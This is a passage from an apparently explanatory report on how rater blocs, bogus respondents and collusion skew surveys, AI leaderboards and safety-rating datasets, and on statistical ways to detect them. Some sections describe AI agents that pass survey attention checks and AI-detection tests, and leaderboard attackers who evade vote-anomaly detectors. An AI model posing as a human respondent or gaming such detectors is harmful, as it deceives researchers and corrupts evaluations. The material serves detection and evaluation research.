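The smallest survey was the most accurate, with 95% intervals that contained the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 waves. The Facebook survey's intervals were too narrow to see on a graph and far from the true figure. In April 2021, its weekly sample of about 250,000 had an effective sample size of less than 10.

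The surveys differed mainly in how they found people. Axios-Ipsos used a panel recruited by post from a list of residential addresses, and Ipsos gave internet access and tablets to panellists who had none at home. The Census Bureau could invite only households for which it had a mobile number or an email address, about 81% of its list. The Facebook survey invited active Facebook users. Even after weighting, only 21% of its respondents had no education beyond high school, compared with 39% of US adults, and 18% had a postgraduate degree, compared with 11%.

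In the Census survey's data for late March, 67% of postgraduates had received a vaccine dose, compared with 39% of people with no education beyond high school. Nobody had organised the postgraduates, but they affected the result just as an over-represented bloc would. Applying the Census survey's vaccination rates to the Facebook survey's mix of education levels produces an overestimate of about 3 points. The Facebook survey's state estimates were 16 points too high in the same month, so education explains only a small part of the error.

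The Census survey shows the same limitation. Its weights corrected for education, race, age and sex, but its estimate was still 14 points too high. Respondents probably differed from other people of the same education and race in ways the weights couldn't capture. Large design effects widened the survey's intervals too, but nearly all of them missed the true value because widening an interval does not move its centre.

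A biased survey can still rank items correctly, which is all a leaderboard needs, if the bias is the same for every item. In March 2021, however, the Facebook survey's ranking of states by vaccination rate had a rank correlation of only 0.31 with the CDC's, where 1 is perfect agreement. By May the correlation had risen to 0.78, although the survey's overall error had grown.

The comparison has some weaknesses. The CDC's counts contained errors, so Bradley and colleagues repeated the analysis assuming that the counts were off by 5% or 10%. The surveys also worded their questions differently, and Facebook's partners intended their survey mainly for comparisons across places, groups and time. But the pattern also appeared in India. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compared two surveys there, one with a median of 25,000 responses and the other with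 about 2,700. The larger survey's estimation error averaged 37%, and the smaller one's averaged 14%.

### Bogus respondents in opt-in polls

People join *opt-in polls* by signing up, usually for money or other rewards, and some of them answer insincerely. In *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents*, Kennedy, Hatley and colleagues (2020) studied more than 60,000 interviews from six online sources for Pew Research Center. They counted respondents as bogus if they took the survey more than once, reported living abroad, repeatedly gave answers unrelated to the question, or approved of everything. By this definition, 4–7% of opt-in respondents were bogus, compared with 1% in two panels recruited at random from residential addresses.

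These people favoured positive answers, whereas random answers would mostly have blurred the results. Of the bogus respondents, 78% approved of Donald Trump's performance as president and 84% approved of Barack Obama's health care law, a combination rare among Americans. Some answered questions about politics as though they were reviewing a product. They form a voting bloc without coordinating, because they make the same guess about which answers will please whoever is paying.

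The effect of bogus respondents depended on the question. They made up 7% of the sample from a crowdsourcing site, and when Pew Research Center removed them, the share who thought the country was heading in the right direction fell from 37% to 33%. That drop implies that roughly nine in ten of them had chosen the positive answer. But in two of the opt-in panels, removing bogus respondents did not change the results at all when the question was which party people trusted more on the economy. Neither party's name was an obviously positive answer, so the bogus respondents did not favor the same one. Preference votes between two unnamed chatbots may also lack an obvious positive option, whereas a question such as "Is this answer helpful?" has one.

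The usual quality checks missed most bogus respondents. Kennedy and colleagues found that 84% of them passed a question designed to catch people who weren't reading, and 87% passed a speed check. The people who failed such checks had political views close to the average, so removing only them would have changed the results little.

More elaborate screening has had mixed results. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, tested three methods on 11,114 respondents whom Pew had surveyed in November 2024:

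| Method | Share of respondents flagged | "Yes" to at least 10 of 15 questions among those left |
|---|---|---|
| No screening | n/a | 7% |
| Questions about near-impossible experiences | 18% | 1% |
| Automated screening before the survey | 48% | 2% |
| Matching to a register of voters | 64% | 12% |

The near-impossible experiences included visiting the International Space Station, which 10% of respondents claimed to have done. Matching to the register backfired because it removed everyone who declined to give a name and address, and they were less likely to be bogus respondents than those who agreed.

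All three methods also made the estimate of the 2024 presidential vote worse. The sample already overstated support for the Democrats, and bogus respondents tended to say they had voted for the winner, Trump. These two errors had partly cancelled, so removing the bogus respondents increased the overall error. Similarly, an evaluator who removes one bloc can't assume that the aggregate rating is now closer to the target population's.

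### AI-generated respondents

Bogus survey respondents can now be AI agents as well as people. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an agent that completed surveys on its own. It gave coherent answers and passed the study's attention checks and tests for AI, so a coherent answer no longer proves that the respondent is human. The experiment did not measure how many such agents were already taking surveys.

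Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried to measure how common AI-agent responses are in online surveys. They first gave 12 tests to AI agents and to 211 people who took the survey in person. Many of the people failed some of the tests, so the researchers kept five that distinguished well between people and AI agents, including one based on detecting inhuman typing patterns and one using instructions hidden in transparent text. Only 2.4% of the people failed any of the five. On seven online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on a sample from Amazon's MTurk.

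These rates are inexact counts of AI agents because a person who looked up an answer and pasted it in might fail, and an agent built with full knowledge of the tests passed every one it attempted. That agent took 22.5 minutes, compared with 8.2 for a human, and cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. Using it for profit would therefore have lost money, but someone who wanted to change the result might be willing to pay.

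The suspect responses shifted at least one result. Respondents who failed the tests gave an average rating of 2.47 when asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys, and those who passed gave 1.04. The MTurk sample's average was 2.33, far above the 0.86 of the people tested in person. After the researchers excluded the suspect responses, the MTurk average fell to 1.22, no longer significantly different from the in-person average. The question was an extreme case because it asked about the behaviour that had put these responses in the sample.

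Researchers disagree about how serious the problem is. In a reply to Westwood, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that he and others overstate the threat and confuse separate risks. They disclose that one of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected the reply. Zhang and colleagues' results partly support both sides, because Prolific's failure rate was close to that of verified humans but MTurk's was not. Humans also commit an older form of organised fraud. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, a researcher named Litman found online networks whose members traded advice on getting into paid surveys and bought and sold MTurk identities.

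### Why more items per rater do not replace more raters

An evaluator can also enlarge a dataset by asking the same people to rate more answers. Suppose 20 raters each judge the same 500 answers, giving 10,000 verdicts, of which 39% are "unsafe". If the evaluator treats the verdicts as independent, the margin of error is 1 point. But some raters are stricter than others, so for the design effect each rater is a cluster of 500 verdicts. If the share of answers a rater calls unsafe varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 15 points, the average of 20 raters has a standard error of at least 15 / √20 = 3.4 points. The true margin is about 6.6 points, and adding more answers cannot make it much smaller.

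A bloc's share of the verdicts stays the same when each rater judges more answers. A bloc of 3 among 20 raters supplies 15% of the verdicts whether each person rates 50 answers or 5,000.

In *Forest vs Tree* (2025), Pandita, Korn and colleagues at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology studied how best to divide a fixed number of ratings between more items and more ratings per item. They simulated comparing two AI models, A and B, against human ratings. Model A's responses had the same distribution as the humans', and model B's had a partly corrupted version of it, so A was better by design. The researchers varied the number of items and the number of ratings per item, from 1 to 500, and checked when a statistical test could tell the models apart. They fitted the simulation to real datasets, including the 350 conversations of DICES.

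The number of ratings needed, and how many each conversation needed, depended on the measure. When the researchers scored models by how often their output matched the majority label, 1,000 ratings were enough on the DICES-based data, with one per conversation. When they compared the full distribution of responses, 500 were enough, with 80 per conversation. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, conclude that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few and that reliable results often require more than ten.

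That advice has limits. At 80 ratings per conversation, a budget of 500 ratings covers only about six conversations, too few to represent every kind of harm a chatbot might cause. The best number also depended on the statistical criterion. For the same measure and data, the confidence interval was narrowest with 7 ratings per conversation. The researchers have not checked the results by collecting new data. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) studied a different task, predicting how a panel would label emotions. It found that spreading a fixed budget across more items worked better than concentrating it on fewer, at all 15 budget sizes tested, but it presents this result as specific to its data.

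More importantly for blocs, the simulation in *Forest vs Tree* drew every rating independently, so it had no raters who were consistently strict from one item to the next. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, corrected this by resampling real raters along with all their verdicts. On DICES, with 5,000 ratings and majority labels, the p-value (the chance of seeing such a difference if the models were equally good) rose from 0.019 to 0.045, which means that ignoring raters' habits had made the evidence look stronger than it was.

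The effect was larger when different people rated different items. In a dataset of social media comments, the same group of raters had judged each batch of 20. When the simulation accounted for these batches, the number of ratings needed to tell the models apart rose from 500 to 2,500 on several measures. Both experiments concern variance, so they show how many raters an evaluator needs for a precise estimate. Recruiting more raters from a channel that over-represents a bloc will make the estimate more precise, but it will still be skewed toward the bloc's views.

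### What a leaderboard's confidence interval leaves out

Leaderboards publish margins of error too, such as the 10 and 5 points for the two leading models in the Arena ranking described earlier. A margin calculated from the votes alone shows roughly how far a score might move if the same kind of voters cast another set of votes. It doesn't show how far the score is from the one a different population would produce.

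Suppose two models are equally good, but 2% of the votes come from a bloc that always picks A. As calculated earlier, the bloc gives A a lead of about 7 points. After 10,000 votes, the margin of error on that lead is also about 7 points, so a cautious reader would call the contest undecided. After a million votes, the margin is 0.7 points, but the lead is still 7 and now looks beyond doubt. Arena's total of more than 82 million votes therefore makes its scores precise but doesn't make them representative.

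The interval may also understate sampling error. If the calculation treats every vote as independent, it ignores the correlation between votes cast by the same person. Someone who likes long answers, for example, will tend to favour the wordier model each time. If everyone votes ten times and the correlation between one person's votes is 0.05, the design effect is 1.45 and the interval should be about 20% wider. It would need to be wider still if a few people voted far more often than the rest.

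Timing can create batches like those in the social media data. A new AI model's first votes come from people who visit the site in the weeks after its release, while an older model's votes come from several years of visitors. Under the Bradley–Terry model, any difference between those groups of voters shows up as a difference between the AI models.

This matters little if the goal is only to learn what Arena's own voters prefer, since the pool and the target population are then almost the same. For any wider population, the size of the error is unknown. A government agency's count of doses revealed the vaccine surveys' errors, but nobody has a comparable count of which chatbot people prefer. The nearest substitute would be to have a small random sample of the target population vote on the same pairs of answers. A thousand such votes on one pair would have a margin of error of about 22 points,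 which is too wide to separate first place from second but narrow enough to reveal a large distortion.

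## How can a bloc be detected?

To detect a bloc, an evaluator looks for raters who agree with one another more than chance would explain, then checks whether the result changes when those raters are given less weight. Both steps are fairly simple if each rater's group is known. If the evaluator knows only which ratings came from the same person, they can find raters who judge alike but can seldom tell whether those raters coordinated. If only totals are available, such as how often one model beat another, even a bloc of 40% can be undetectable.

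### When the raters' groups are known

GRASP, the framework from Prabhakaran and colleagues, starts from two quantities. *In-group cohesion* is how far the members of a group agree with one another, and *cross-group cohesion* is how far they agree with raters outside it. High in-group cohesion means little alone, because on an easy task everyone agrees with everyone. The *Group Association Index* (GAI) therefore divides one by the other:

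GAI = in-group cohesion / cross-group cohesion

A GAI of 1 means that members agree with outsiders as much as with each other, and a higher value means that they agree more with each other. A value below 1 means that they agree more with outsiders, possibly because the group contains subgroups with different views.

The simplest measure of cohesion is the share of answers on which two raters give the same verdict. Suppose six raters judge four answers:

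| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters 1–3 | unsafe | unsafe | safe | safe |
| Raters 4–6 | safe | unsafe | safe | unsafe |

Raters in the same trio agree on every answer, so in-group cohesion is 1. Raters from different trios agree on two of the four answers, so cross-group cohesion is 0.5. The GAI is 1 / 0.5 = 2.

Simple agreement is misleading when one verdict is much more common than the other. Two raters who each call a random 90% of answers safe will agree 82% of the time without reading anything. *Krippendorff's alpha* corrects for this:

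alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

The expected disagreement is what would occur if the raters gave the same mix of verdicts without regard to the answers. For the two careless raters, observed and expected disagreement are both 18%, so alpha is 0. Perfect agreement gives an alpha of 1. Values on subjective tasks are usually low. Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, put typical values for judgements of online toxicity at 0.2 to 0.4, well below the 0.6 that journals often expect.

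Their paper also gives a cross-group version of alpha, called *cross-replication reliability* or XRR. The formula is the same, except that every pair of raters has one member from each group. GRASP's published GAI values are alpha divided by XRR. In the toy case, the two trios disagree on half the answers, as they would by chance, so XRR is 0 and the ratio is undefined. The ratio is also unstable when XRR is small. A group with an alpha of 0.10 has a GAI of 2 if XRR is 0.05, but 5 if XRR is 0.02.

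A high GAI doesn't always mean that a group has its own opinions. Wong and colleagues show that XRR is roughly the correlation between the two groups' average ratings, corrected for noise, multiplied by the square root of the product of their alphas. Substituting this into the GAI gives:

GAI ≈ √(group's alpha / outsiders' alpha) / correlation between the groups

Suppose a group's average ratings match the outsiders' perfectly, but its alpha is 0.4 and theirs is 0.1. XRR is then about √(0.4 × 0.1) = 0.2, and the GAI is 2 because the group is more consistent than the outsiders, even though it doesn't disagree with them. Wong and colleagues propose dividing XRR by √(0.4 × 0.1), which recovers the correlation between the two groups' average ratings, here 1. An evaluator who finds a high GAI should also calculate this figure to tell whether the cause is a difference of opinion or noisier outsiders.

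This kind of noise is common. In *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2023), 19 raters did two rounds of safety labelling four months apart. Eleven of them contradicted their own earlier answers at least ten times on conversations they saw twice, and one did so 3,199 times.

GRASP's *voting agreement* takes each group's most popular verdict on each item and calculates alpha between the resulting lists. This suits cases where a majority vote will set the label. The values run much higher than XRR because individual raters' quirks cancel out within each group. In *k-Rater Reliability* (2022), for example, agreement on how similar two words are was 0.574 between single raters and 0.940 between averages of 13. A voting agreement of 0.7 is therefore not evidence of more agreement than an XRR of 0.2. Voting agreement can also exaggerate small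 differences. If 51% of one group and 49% of another call an answer unsafe, the groups are almost identical but their majority verdicts differ.

### Could chance explain the pattern?

Some groups formed at random will also have a GAI above 1. Standard significance tests can't rule out chance here because they treat ratings as independent, while each rater supplies many. Prabhakaran and colleagues use a *permutation test* instead. They keep each rater's verdicts together, shuffle the group labels among the raters many times, and recalculate the GAI after each shuffle. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a GAI at least as extreme as the real one.

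In the toy case there are only 20 ways to choose three raters out of six, so one can check every labelling. Two of them pick out the original trios, and each has a GAI of 2. The other 18 combine two raters from one trio with one from the other. For these, in-group agreement is 2/3, cross-group agreement is 13/18, and the GAI is 0.92. Since 2 of the 20 labellings have a GAI as high as the real one's, p is 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Six raters are too few to bring p below that threshold, however many answers they give. If the trios kept up the same pattern over 400 answers, there would still be 20 labellings and p would still be 0.10. With four raters on each side there are 70 labellings, and p falls to 2/70, or 0.03.

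GRASP's formula counts only shuffles that strictly exceed the observed value. In the toy case none do, so the p-value is zero. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) explains that this cannot be right because the real labelling is one of the possible labellings, so at least one always matches the observed value. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives the correct formula for random shuffles, (b + 1) / (w + 1), where w is the number of shuffles and b is the number that equal or exceed the observed value. If none of 999 shuffles does, p is 0.001. With a hundred raters the two counts hardly differ, but a p-value of zero remains significant after any correction for multiple tests.

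GRASP's formula also counts only the shuffles that fall on the same side of the median as the observed value. At a threshold of 0.05, it therefore marks 10% of random groups as significant, the highest 5% and the lowest 5%. Prabhakaran and colleagues report seven measures for each of 20 groups in the DICES conversations, so about 14 of the 140 tests would look significant by chance alone.

They therefore mark separately the results that remain significant after the *Benjamini–Hochberg correction*, which limits the expected share of false positives among the findings. For m tests, the evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 × 1/m, the second with 0.05 × 2/m, and so on. The last p-value at or below its threshold counts as a finding, as do all those before it. Suppose five groups have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.025, 0.045 and 0.30. The thresholds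 are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so three groups pass. Four would pass at 0.05 without a correction, and only one would pass under the stricter Bonferroni correction, which uses a threshold of 0.01 for every group.

Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024) showed in *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* that such findings can be fragile. They applied GRASP to judgements of whether YouTube comments were offensive, then repeated the analysis without 25 raters who had low quality scores. Seven results became significant and seven others lost significance, about as many as chance would produce. They advise against treating these p-values as strict tests, and use them to judge which differences are more likely to be real.

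### Does the group change the result?

A cohesive group can have little effect on the overall result. White men had the highest GAI in the DICES data, but they were only 9 of the 104 raters, so removing all of them could change the share of "unsafe" verdicts on any conversation by at most 8.7 percentage points. To measure a group's effect, the evaluator has to recalculate the result without that group.

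A *removal test* leaves the group out, while a *reweighting test* keeps it but weights it by its share of the target population. Suppose 30 of 100 raters belong to the group, and 24 of them (80%) call an answer unsafe, compared with 28 of the other 70 (40%).

| Weight given to the group | Share who say "unsafe" | Majority label |
|---|---|---|
| 30%, as in the pool | 52% | unsafe |
| 0%, group removed | 40% | safe |
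| 10%, if that is its population share | 44% | safe |
| 28%, if that is its population share | 51.2% | unsafe |

Removing the group flips the label, so the group decided the vote. The pool's label is wrong if the group's true share is 10%, but if the share is 28%, the label is right and deleting the group would introduce an error.

Often nobody knows the true share, especially for a group defined by its tastes. The evaluator can then work out the share at which the label changes, here 25%, and ask whether the group could plausibly be that large. Reweighting also assumes the group's members in the pool are typical of those outside it, which was badly wrong in the vaccine surveys.

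Removing raters shrinks the sample, which can flip a close label even if those raters are not a bloc. In the toy case, answers 1 and 4 are tied at three votes each, so removing any three raters breaks both ties. A fair test compares the effect of removing the suspected bloc with the effect of removing random groups of the same size. In the example with 100 raters, removing 30 at random would produce a "safe" majority about one time in five, but it would bring the unsafe share down to 40% only about 3 times in 10,000. The size of the shift is therefore better evidence of a bloc than the flip.

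These tests are worth running because close votes are fairly common. Aroyo and colleagues found that when 40 raters judged each of 990 conversations, about a quarter of the conversations had between 15 and 25 votes on each side. If 22 of 40 raters say "unsafe" and 18 say "safe", removing six like-minded raters who said "unsafe" changes the majority verdict to "safe".

Reweighting can also work without known groups, if a bloc stands out in some other way. *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* (2023) tested a majority vote that gives less weight to answers from workers who were likely to answer the task anyway. The experiment added artificial colluders, who all gave the same randomly chosen answer to each task, until they supplied half of all labels. The weighted vote held up better than a plain majority vote. But these colluders were easy to discount because they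 answered every task. The method would probably work less well against colluders who answered only as many tasks as everyone else.

### Searching for groups nobody has named

Demographic categories can miss a bloc, but an evaluator who knows which ratings came from the same person can find groups from the ratings themselves. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) describes a method that calculates how often each pair of raters agrees, then uses a clustering algorithm to sort the raters into a preset number of groups, putting those who agree together.

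A *mixture model* assumes there are a few types of rater, each with its own chance of calling each answer unsafe, and estimates how likely each rater is to belong to each type. The fitting procedure alternates between estimating these memberships and updating each type's chances until the estimates settle. For preference votes, each type can have its own set of Bradley–Terry scores. The model also estimates the size of each type, which a reweighting test requires.

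The survey *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) describes a method that groups raters by the correlations between their answers. It then estimates a single underlying answer for each group and combines the groups' answers, so ten raters who copy one another count as one source. When raters' answers depended on each other, this method clearly outperformed those that ignored the dependence.

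Grouping raters by their values can predict ratings better than grouping them by demographics. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) clustered raters by written descriptions of their values, which a language model can use to predict their ratings. On two of four large datasets, two clusters kept 60% and 51% of the information that helped to predict individual raters' ratings, and eight clusters did about as well as a separate description for each rater. The clusters also predicted ratings better than the best demographic grouping of similar size. On the other two datasets, clustering kept much less of the information, so clear blocs are not present in every dataset.

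*Voices in a Crowd* (2024) clusters raters by their labelling behaviour and only then compares the clusters with what is known about the raters. It found minorities within minorities, such as raters who were both right-leaning and highly educated in a pool where most were neither. An analysis by party or education alone would have averaged them with people who judged differently.

Clustering algorithms find groups even when raters answer at random. An algorithm set to make two groups will put raters who happened to agree together, so their GAI will be above 1. The permutation test doesn't fix this, since it assumes that the group labels were assigned without looking at the ratings. A better check is to form the clusters using half of the answers and measure their cohesion on the other half, where the members of a real bloc will still agree.

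Detecting a bloc also requires enough ratings per person. By January 2024, *Chatbot Arena* had collected 243,329 conversations from 90,051 users, about 2.7 each. Its 50 models could form 1,225 pairs. If every pair came up equally often, two average users would have less than a 1% chance of having voted on the same pair. Clustering users by agreement won't work on such sparse data, although a mixture model can still learn from the users who vote often.

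### Testing for coordination

Organised blocs may leave traces that sincere agreement doesn't, most obviously improbably similar answers. Suppose 1,000 raters work independently, and any two have a 70% chance of agreeing on each answer. After 20 answers, about 400 of the 499,500 pairs of raters will have identical records by luck. After 50 answers, the expected number is less than 0.01, so even one identical pair deserves attention.

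The calculation depends on how much raters disagree about the answers. If 95% of raters give the same verdict on each answer, about 3,400 pairs will have identical records after 50 answers even if nobody copies. Shared departures from the usual verdict are therefore stronger evidence of a bloc than agreement in general. The survey *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (2018) describes a method of this kind, which looks for raters whose ratings depend strongly on one another across tasks and diverge from the average.

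For a larger group, the evaluator can't test every possible combination, since even 104 raters form about 2 × 10³¹ subsets. *Detecting Collusion in Peer Review* (2026) narrows the search by relying on colluders' need for some way to find each other. It groups reviewers by research interests and institution, measures how far each group's scores deviate from those expected, and removes members of suspicious groups one at a time to separate colluders from innocent reviewers. AI raters could similarly be grouped by shared contractor or network address.

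*Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (2020) takes a similar approach, linking any two accounts that behave in unexpectedly similar ways and then looking for clusters in the resulting network. Its case studies showed that coordinated accounts aren't necessarily automated, so a test for bots would miss some of them.

The timing of votes is another clue. If a model normally receives two votes a minute, 20 votes in one minute are practically impossible by chance. But votes can also surge without coordination. *Chatbot Arena* recorded spikes in voting whenever it introduced new models or updated the leaderboard, because many people had the same reason to visit.

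Arena's published test examines users one at a time. For each vote, it calculates the share of earlier votes on the same pair that were at least as favourable to the second model. It treats these shares as p-values and keeps a running total equal to −2 times the sum of their logarithms. It compares this total with a threshold at five randomly chosen points in the user's first 100 votes. The random timing makes the checks harder to evade by voting strategically. *SciArena* (2025), a voting platform for answers to scientific questions, adopted the same test.

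If a user keeps voting for the second model in pairs where only 20% of earlier voters did, the total crosses the threshold at the fifteenth such vote, given the significance level of 0.1 used in Arena's trial. Most users never cast that many votes, and an organiser can divide them among accounts. The formula also misses unusual votes for the first model when nobody declares a tie, because those votes always get a p-value of 1 and add nothing to the total.

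The trial used 25 anomalous users, whose prompts were obviously repetitive or meaningless, and 25 normal ones. The test caught 13 of the anomalous users, a true positive rate of 52%, and wrongly flagged one normal user. *Chatbot Arena* gives the true positive rate as 90%, but that figure is the share of flags that were correct (13 of 14). That share would be much lower on a real platform. If 1% of 10,000 users were anomalous, the same rates would produce 52 correct flags and 396 false ones. The false alarm rate is also very uncertain because the trial included only 25 normal users.

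A stricter threshold reduces false alarms. *3D Arena* (2025), which ranks systems that generate 3D models, flags a user only if the probability of their disagreement with the community's consensus is below 0.00001. It flagged 31 of 8,096 accounts, which leaves 99.6% unflagged, but the paper reports "99.75% user authenticity". An unflagged account also isn't necessarily authentic.

### Why sincere minorities look like colluders

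These user-level tests measure how far a user's votes are from the majority's. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) states the underlying assumption that honest users will have similar preferences and malicious users will deviate from them. Its test uses past voting to estimate the probability of each of a user's votes, multiplies those probabilities, and flags the user if fewer than 1% of simulated honest users would have a product that low.

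Suppose a population is split into two sincere camps, 60% and 40%, that disagree about every pair of models. If the test compares each vote with the overall result for that pair, it assigns every vote from the smaller camp a probability of 40%. After six votes, the probability of a member's record is 0.4⁶, or 0.4%, and the test flags that user. Every vote from the larger camp has a probability of 60%, which makes its members' records the most probable ones, so the test never flags them. The test would eventually remove everyone in the smaller camp who kept voting, even though they are as honest and consistent as the larger camp.

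In the paper's simulations, the test could catch attackers who always backed their target model and voted at random otherwise, but it could not readily catch those who followed the public leaderboard in all other contests, because their votes looked ordinary. The paper proposes publishing a slightly scrambled leaderboard, which would make voters who copy it easier to detect. More scrambling catches more attackers but makes the ranking less accurate for honest readers. The paper acknowledges that an attacker with enough money could hire real people to cast votes that no test would catch.

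Studies of social media have run into the same difficulty. *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis* (2020) found that many of its false alarms came from legitimate communities acting together, and others from people reacting online to real events. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) distinguishes between coordination, inauthenticity and harm. Activists may coordinate openly and sincerely, for example, and a person with a single fake account is inauthentic without coordinating. The paper reports that researchers have had good results in detecting coordination but only limited success in telling whether it is authentic.

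*Incentivizing an Unknown Crowd* (2021) goes further and claims that collusion is impossible to detect without some correct answers for comparison. This is too strong in general, since 50 identical answers to contested questions are some evidence of collusion, but it is close to true for subjective ratings, where no correct answer exists and votes alone rarely show why people agree. One clue is which models are being compared when people agree. People who sincerely prefer short answers will agree across many different models, while people recruited to support one model may agree only when that model appears. Evidence from outside the ratings, such as a call for votes, a payment or a shared device, is more convincing.

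Quality filters can remove minorities without anyone suspecting collusion. CrowdTruth, a framework for assessing crowdsourced data, gives each rater a quality score based on how well they agree with other raters, adjusted for how ambiguous the items are. Pandita and colleagues removed everyone who scored below 0.1 from two datasets:

| Raters removed | Democratic-leaning | Republican-leaning | Independent |
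|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive YouTube comments | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Toxic social media comments | 3 | 12 | 2 |

In the toxicity data, 12 of the 17 people removed leaned Republican. They may have been careless, or they may have had a different idea of what is toxic. Agreement (alpha) among Republican men rose from 0.155 to 0.372 after the filtering, so those removed had disagreed with other Republicans too. This suggests carelessness, or at least is evidence against a united bloc.

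Raters who sincerely hold a minority view would still risk being judged unreliable in such data. Each batch of comments had only five raters, so a rater's score depended on four other people. If a fifth of all raters share an unusual view, someone who holds it has a 41% chance of being placed with four people who don't, which would make them look unreliable.

Nearly all the cohesion measures rose after the filtering in both datasets. Removing people who disagree tends to raise agreement, so the rise doesn't prove that the data improved. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that CrowdTruth is designed to dissolve disagreement. An evaluator who wants to find blocs should therefore measure cohesion before applying such a filter, and check which groups lose members.

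### When only totals are available

Leaderboards often publish how many times each model beat each other model without linking the votes to voters. These counts can be identical for very different electorates, as in the two imaginary ones from Haghtalab and colleagues introduced earlier. The divided electorate has two opposite camps and the mixed one has ten different preference orders, but in both, the model that comes earlier in the alphabet wins each of the 15 possible pairings by 60% to 40%.

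In the divided electorate, 40% of users rank model *f* first and the rest rank it last, while in the mixed electorate every user ranks it fourth. Yet it loses to each of its rivals by 60 to 40 in both.

No analysis of the totals can tell these electorates apart, because their totals are identical. Collecting more votes would only make the estimates of the 60–40 splits more precise. The totals don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, under which *a* should beat *f* by more than it beats *b*. This misfit suggests that a single scale of quality is inadequate, but it is the same in the electorate with two hostile camps as in the one without them.

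An evaluator can distinguish the two electorates by linking two votes from the same person, but not from unlinked votes, even millions of them. In the divided electorate, everyone who prefers *f* to *e* also prefers *b* to *a*, so 40% of users hold both preferences. In the mixed electorate, only 10% do. Among 20 users who had voted on both pairs, an evaluator would expect about eight to hold both preferences in the first case and two in the second. These figures assume, as Haghtalab and colleagues do, that people vote consistently. Real voters would be less consistent, which would make the difference harder to see, but a modest number of linked votes would still reveal it.

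Vote totals broken down by language, task or week can expose a bloc whose members share a language or arrived together, but not one spread evenly across the categories. Analysts can also remove votes to see how few it takes to change the ranking, but this measures how fragile the ranking is, not whether a bloc produced it. To let outsiders look for blocs, a platform therefore has to release votes with an anonymous identifier for each voter.

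## Do safety-rating pools contain blocs that change the verdict?

Safety-rating pools contain groups that lean one way, but researchers have not found one united enough to control results across a dataset. In DICES, the dataset with the most raters per answer, most groups' majority verdict differs from the other raters' majority verdict on roughly one conversation in ten, rising to about one in five for White raters. Changing a group's share of the pool can change the verdict only on those conversations, and usually on just some of them.

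### Loose blocs in DICES

Testers held the 350 DICES conversations with LaMDA, a system Google described in 2022, so the answers are old by current standards. About 22% of the conversations were about race, which probably makes raters of different races disagree more than they would about everyday requests.

Prabhakaran and colleagues calculated the GAI, which divides agreement inside a group by agreement with outsiders, for 20 groups among the 104 raters. These are the groups defined by both race and gender whose GAI differed from that of random groups at the 0.05 level:

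| Group | Raters | Agreement within group (alpha) | Agreement with outsiders (XRR) | GAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.262 |
| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.196 |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.130 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.752 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.540 |

All of these agreement figures are low on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. White men chose "safe" over "unsafe" by nearly three to one. Two people choosing at random in that ratio would disagree on about 37% of conversations, while pairs of White men, with an alpha of 0.218, disagreed on about 29%. They agreed more often than chance would predict, but far less often than members of a party voting on instructions would.

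The correction from Wong and colleagues helps to tell whether a group's high GAI comes from a distinct opinion or only from consistency. If the outsiders' alpha is about 0.17, which is typical of this pool, the estimated correlation between the group's ratings and the outsiders' is about 0.99 for Latine women and for Black women. These two groups seem to have ranked the conversations much as everyone else did, but with less noise. The correlation for White men is 0.90, a modest sign of different opinions. For White women and Asian women the estimate is slightly above 1, which is impossible for a true correlation and reflects sampling error. These two groups do not look like blocs, since their low GAIs probably mean that members judged inconsistently or belonged to subgroups with different views.

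Only six of the 140 results that Prabhakaran and colleagues report for DICES remain significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. Four of those six are for White men, a group of nine raters. Age and gender had no significant effect on their own.

White men's lean toward "safe" also had little effect on the average. Excluding "unsure" verdicts, about 25% of white men's verdicts were "unsafe", compared with about 36% of other raters'. Raising white men's share of the pool from 9% to 17% would lower the overall unsafe rate by only about one percentage point. The effect on a particular conversation could be larger, because an average lean of 11 points could be 40 points on one topic and zero on another.

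The pool may also have lost some sincere dissenters before anyone measured cohesion. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 people for low-quality work, such as working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) report in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, a study of the same raters, that unusually frequent disagreement with others also raised suspicion, although the researchers inspected each case by hand before removing anyone. The filter removed 14 of 61 men but only 5 of 62 women, and 6 of 29 Black raters but none of the 22 Latine raters. Careless work may explain these differences.

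### An answer on which White and Black raters disagreed

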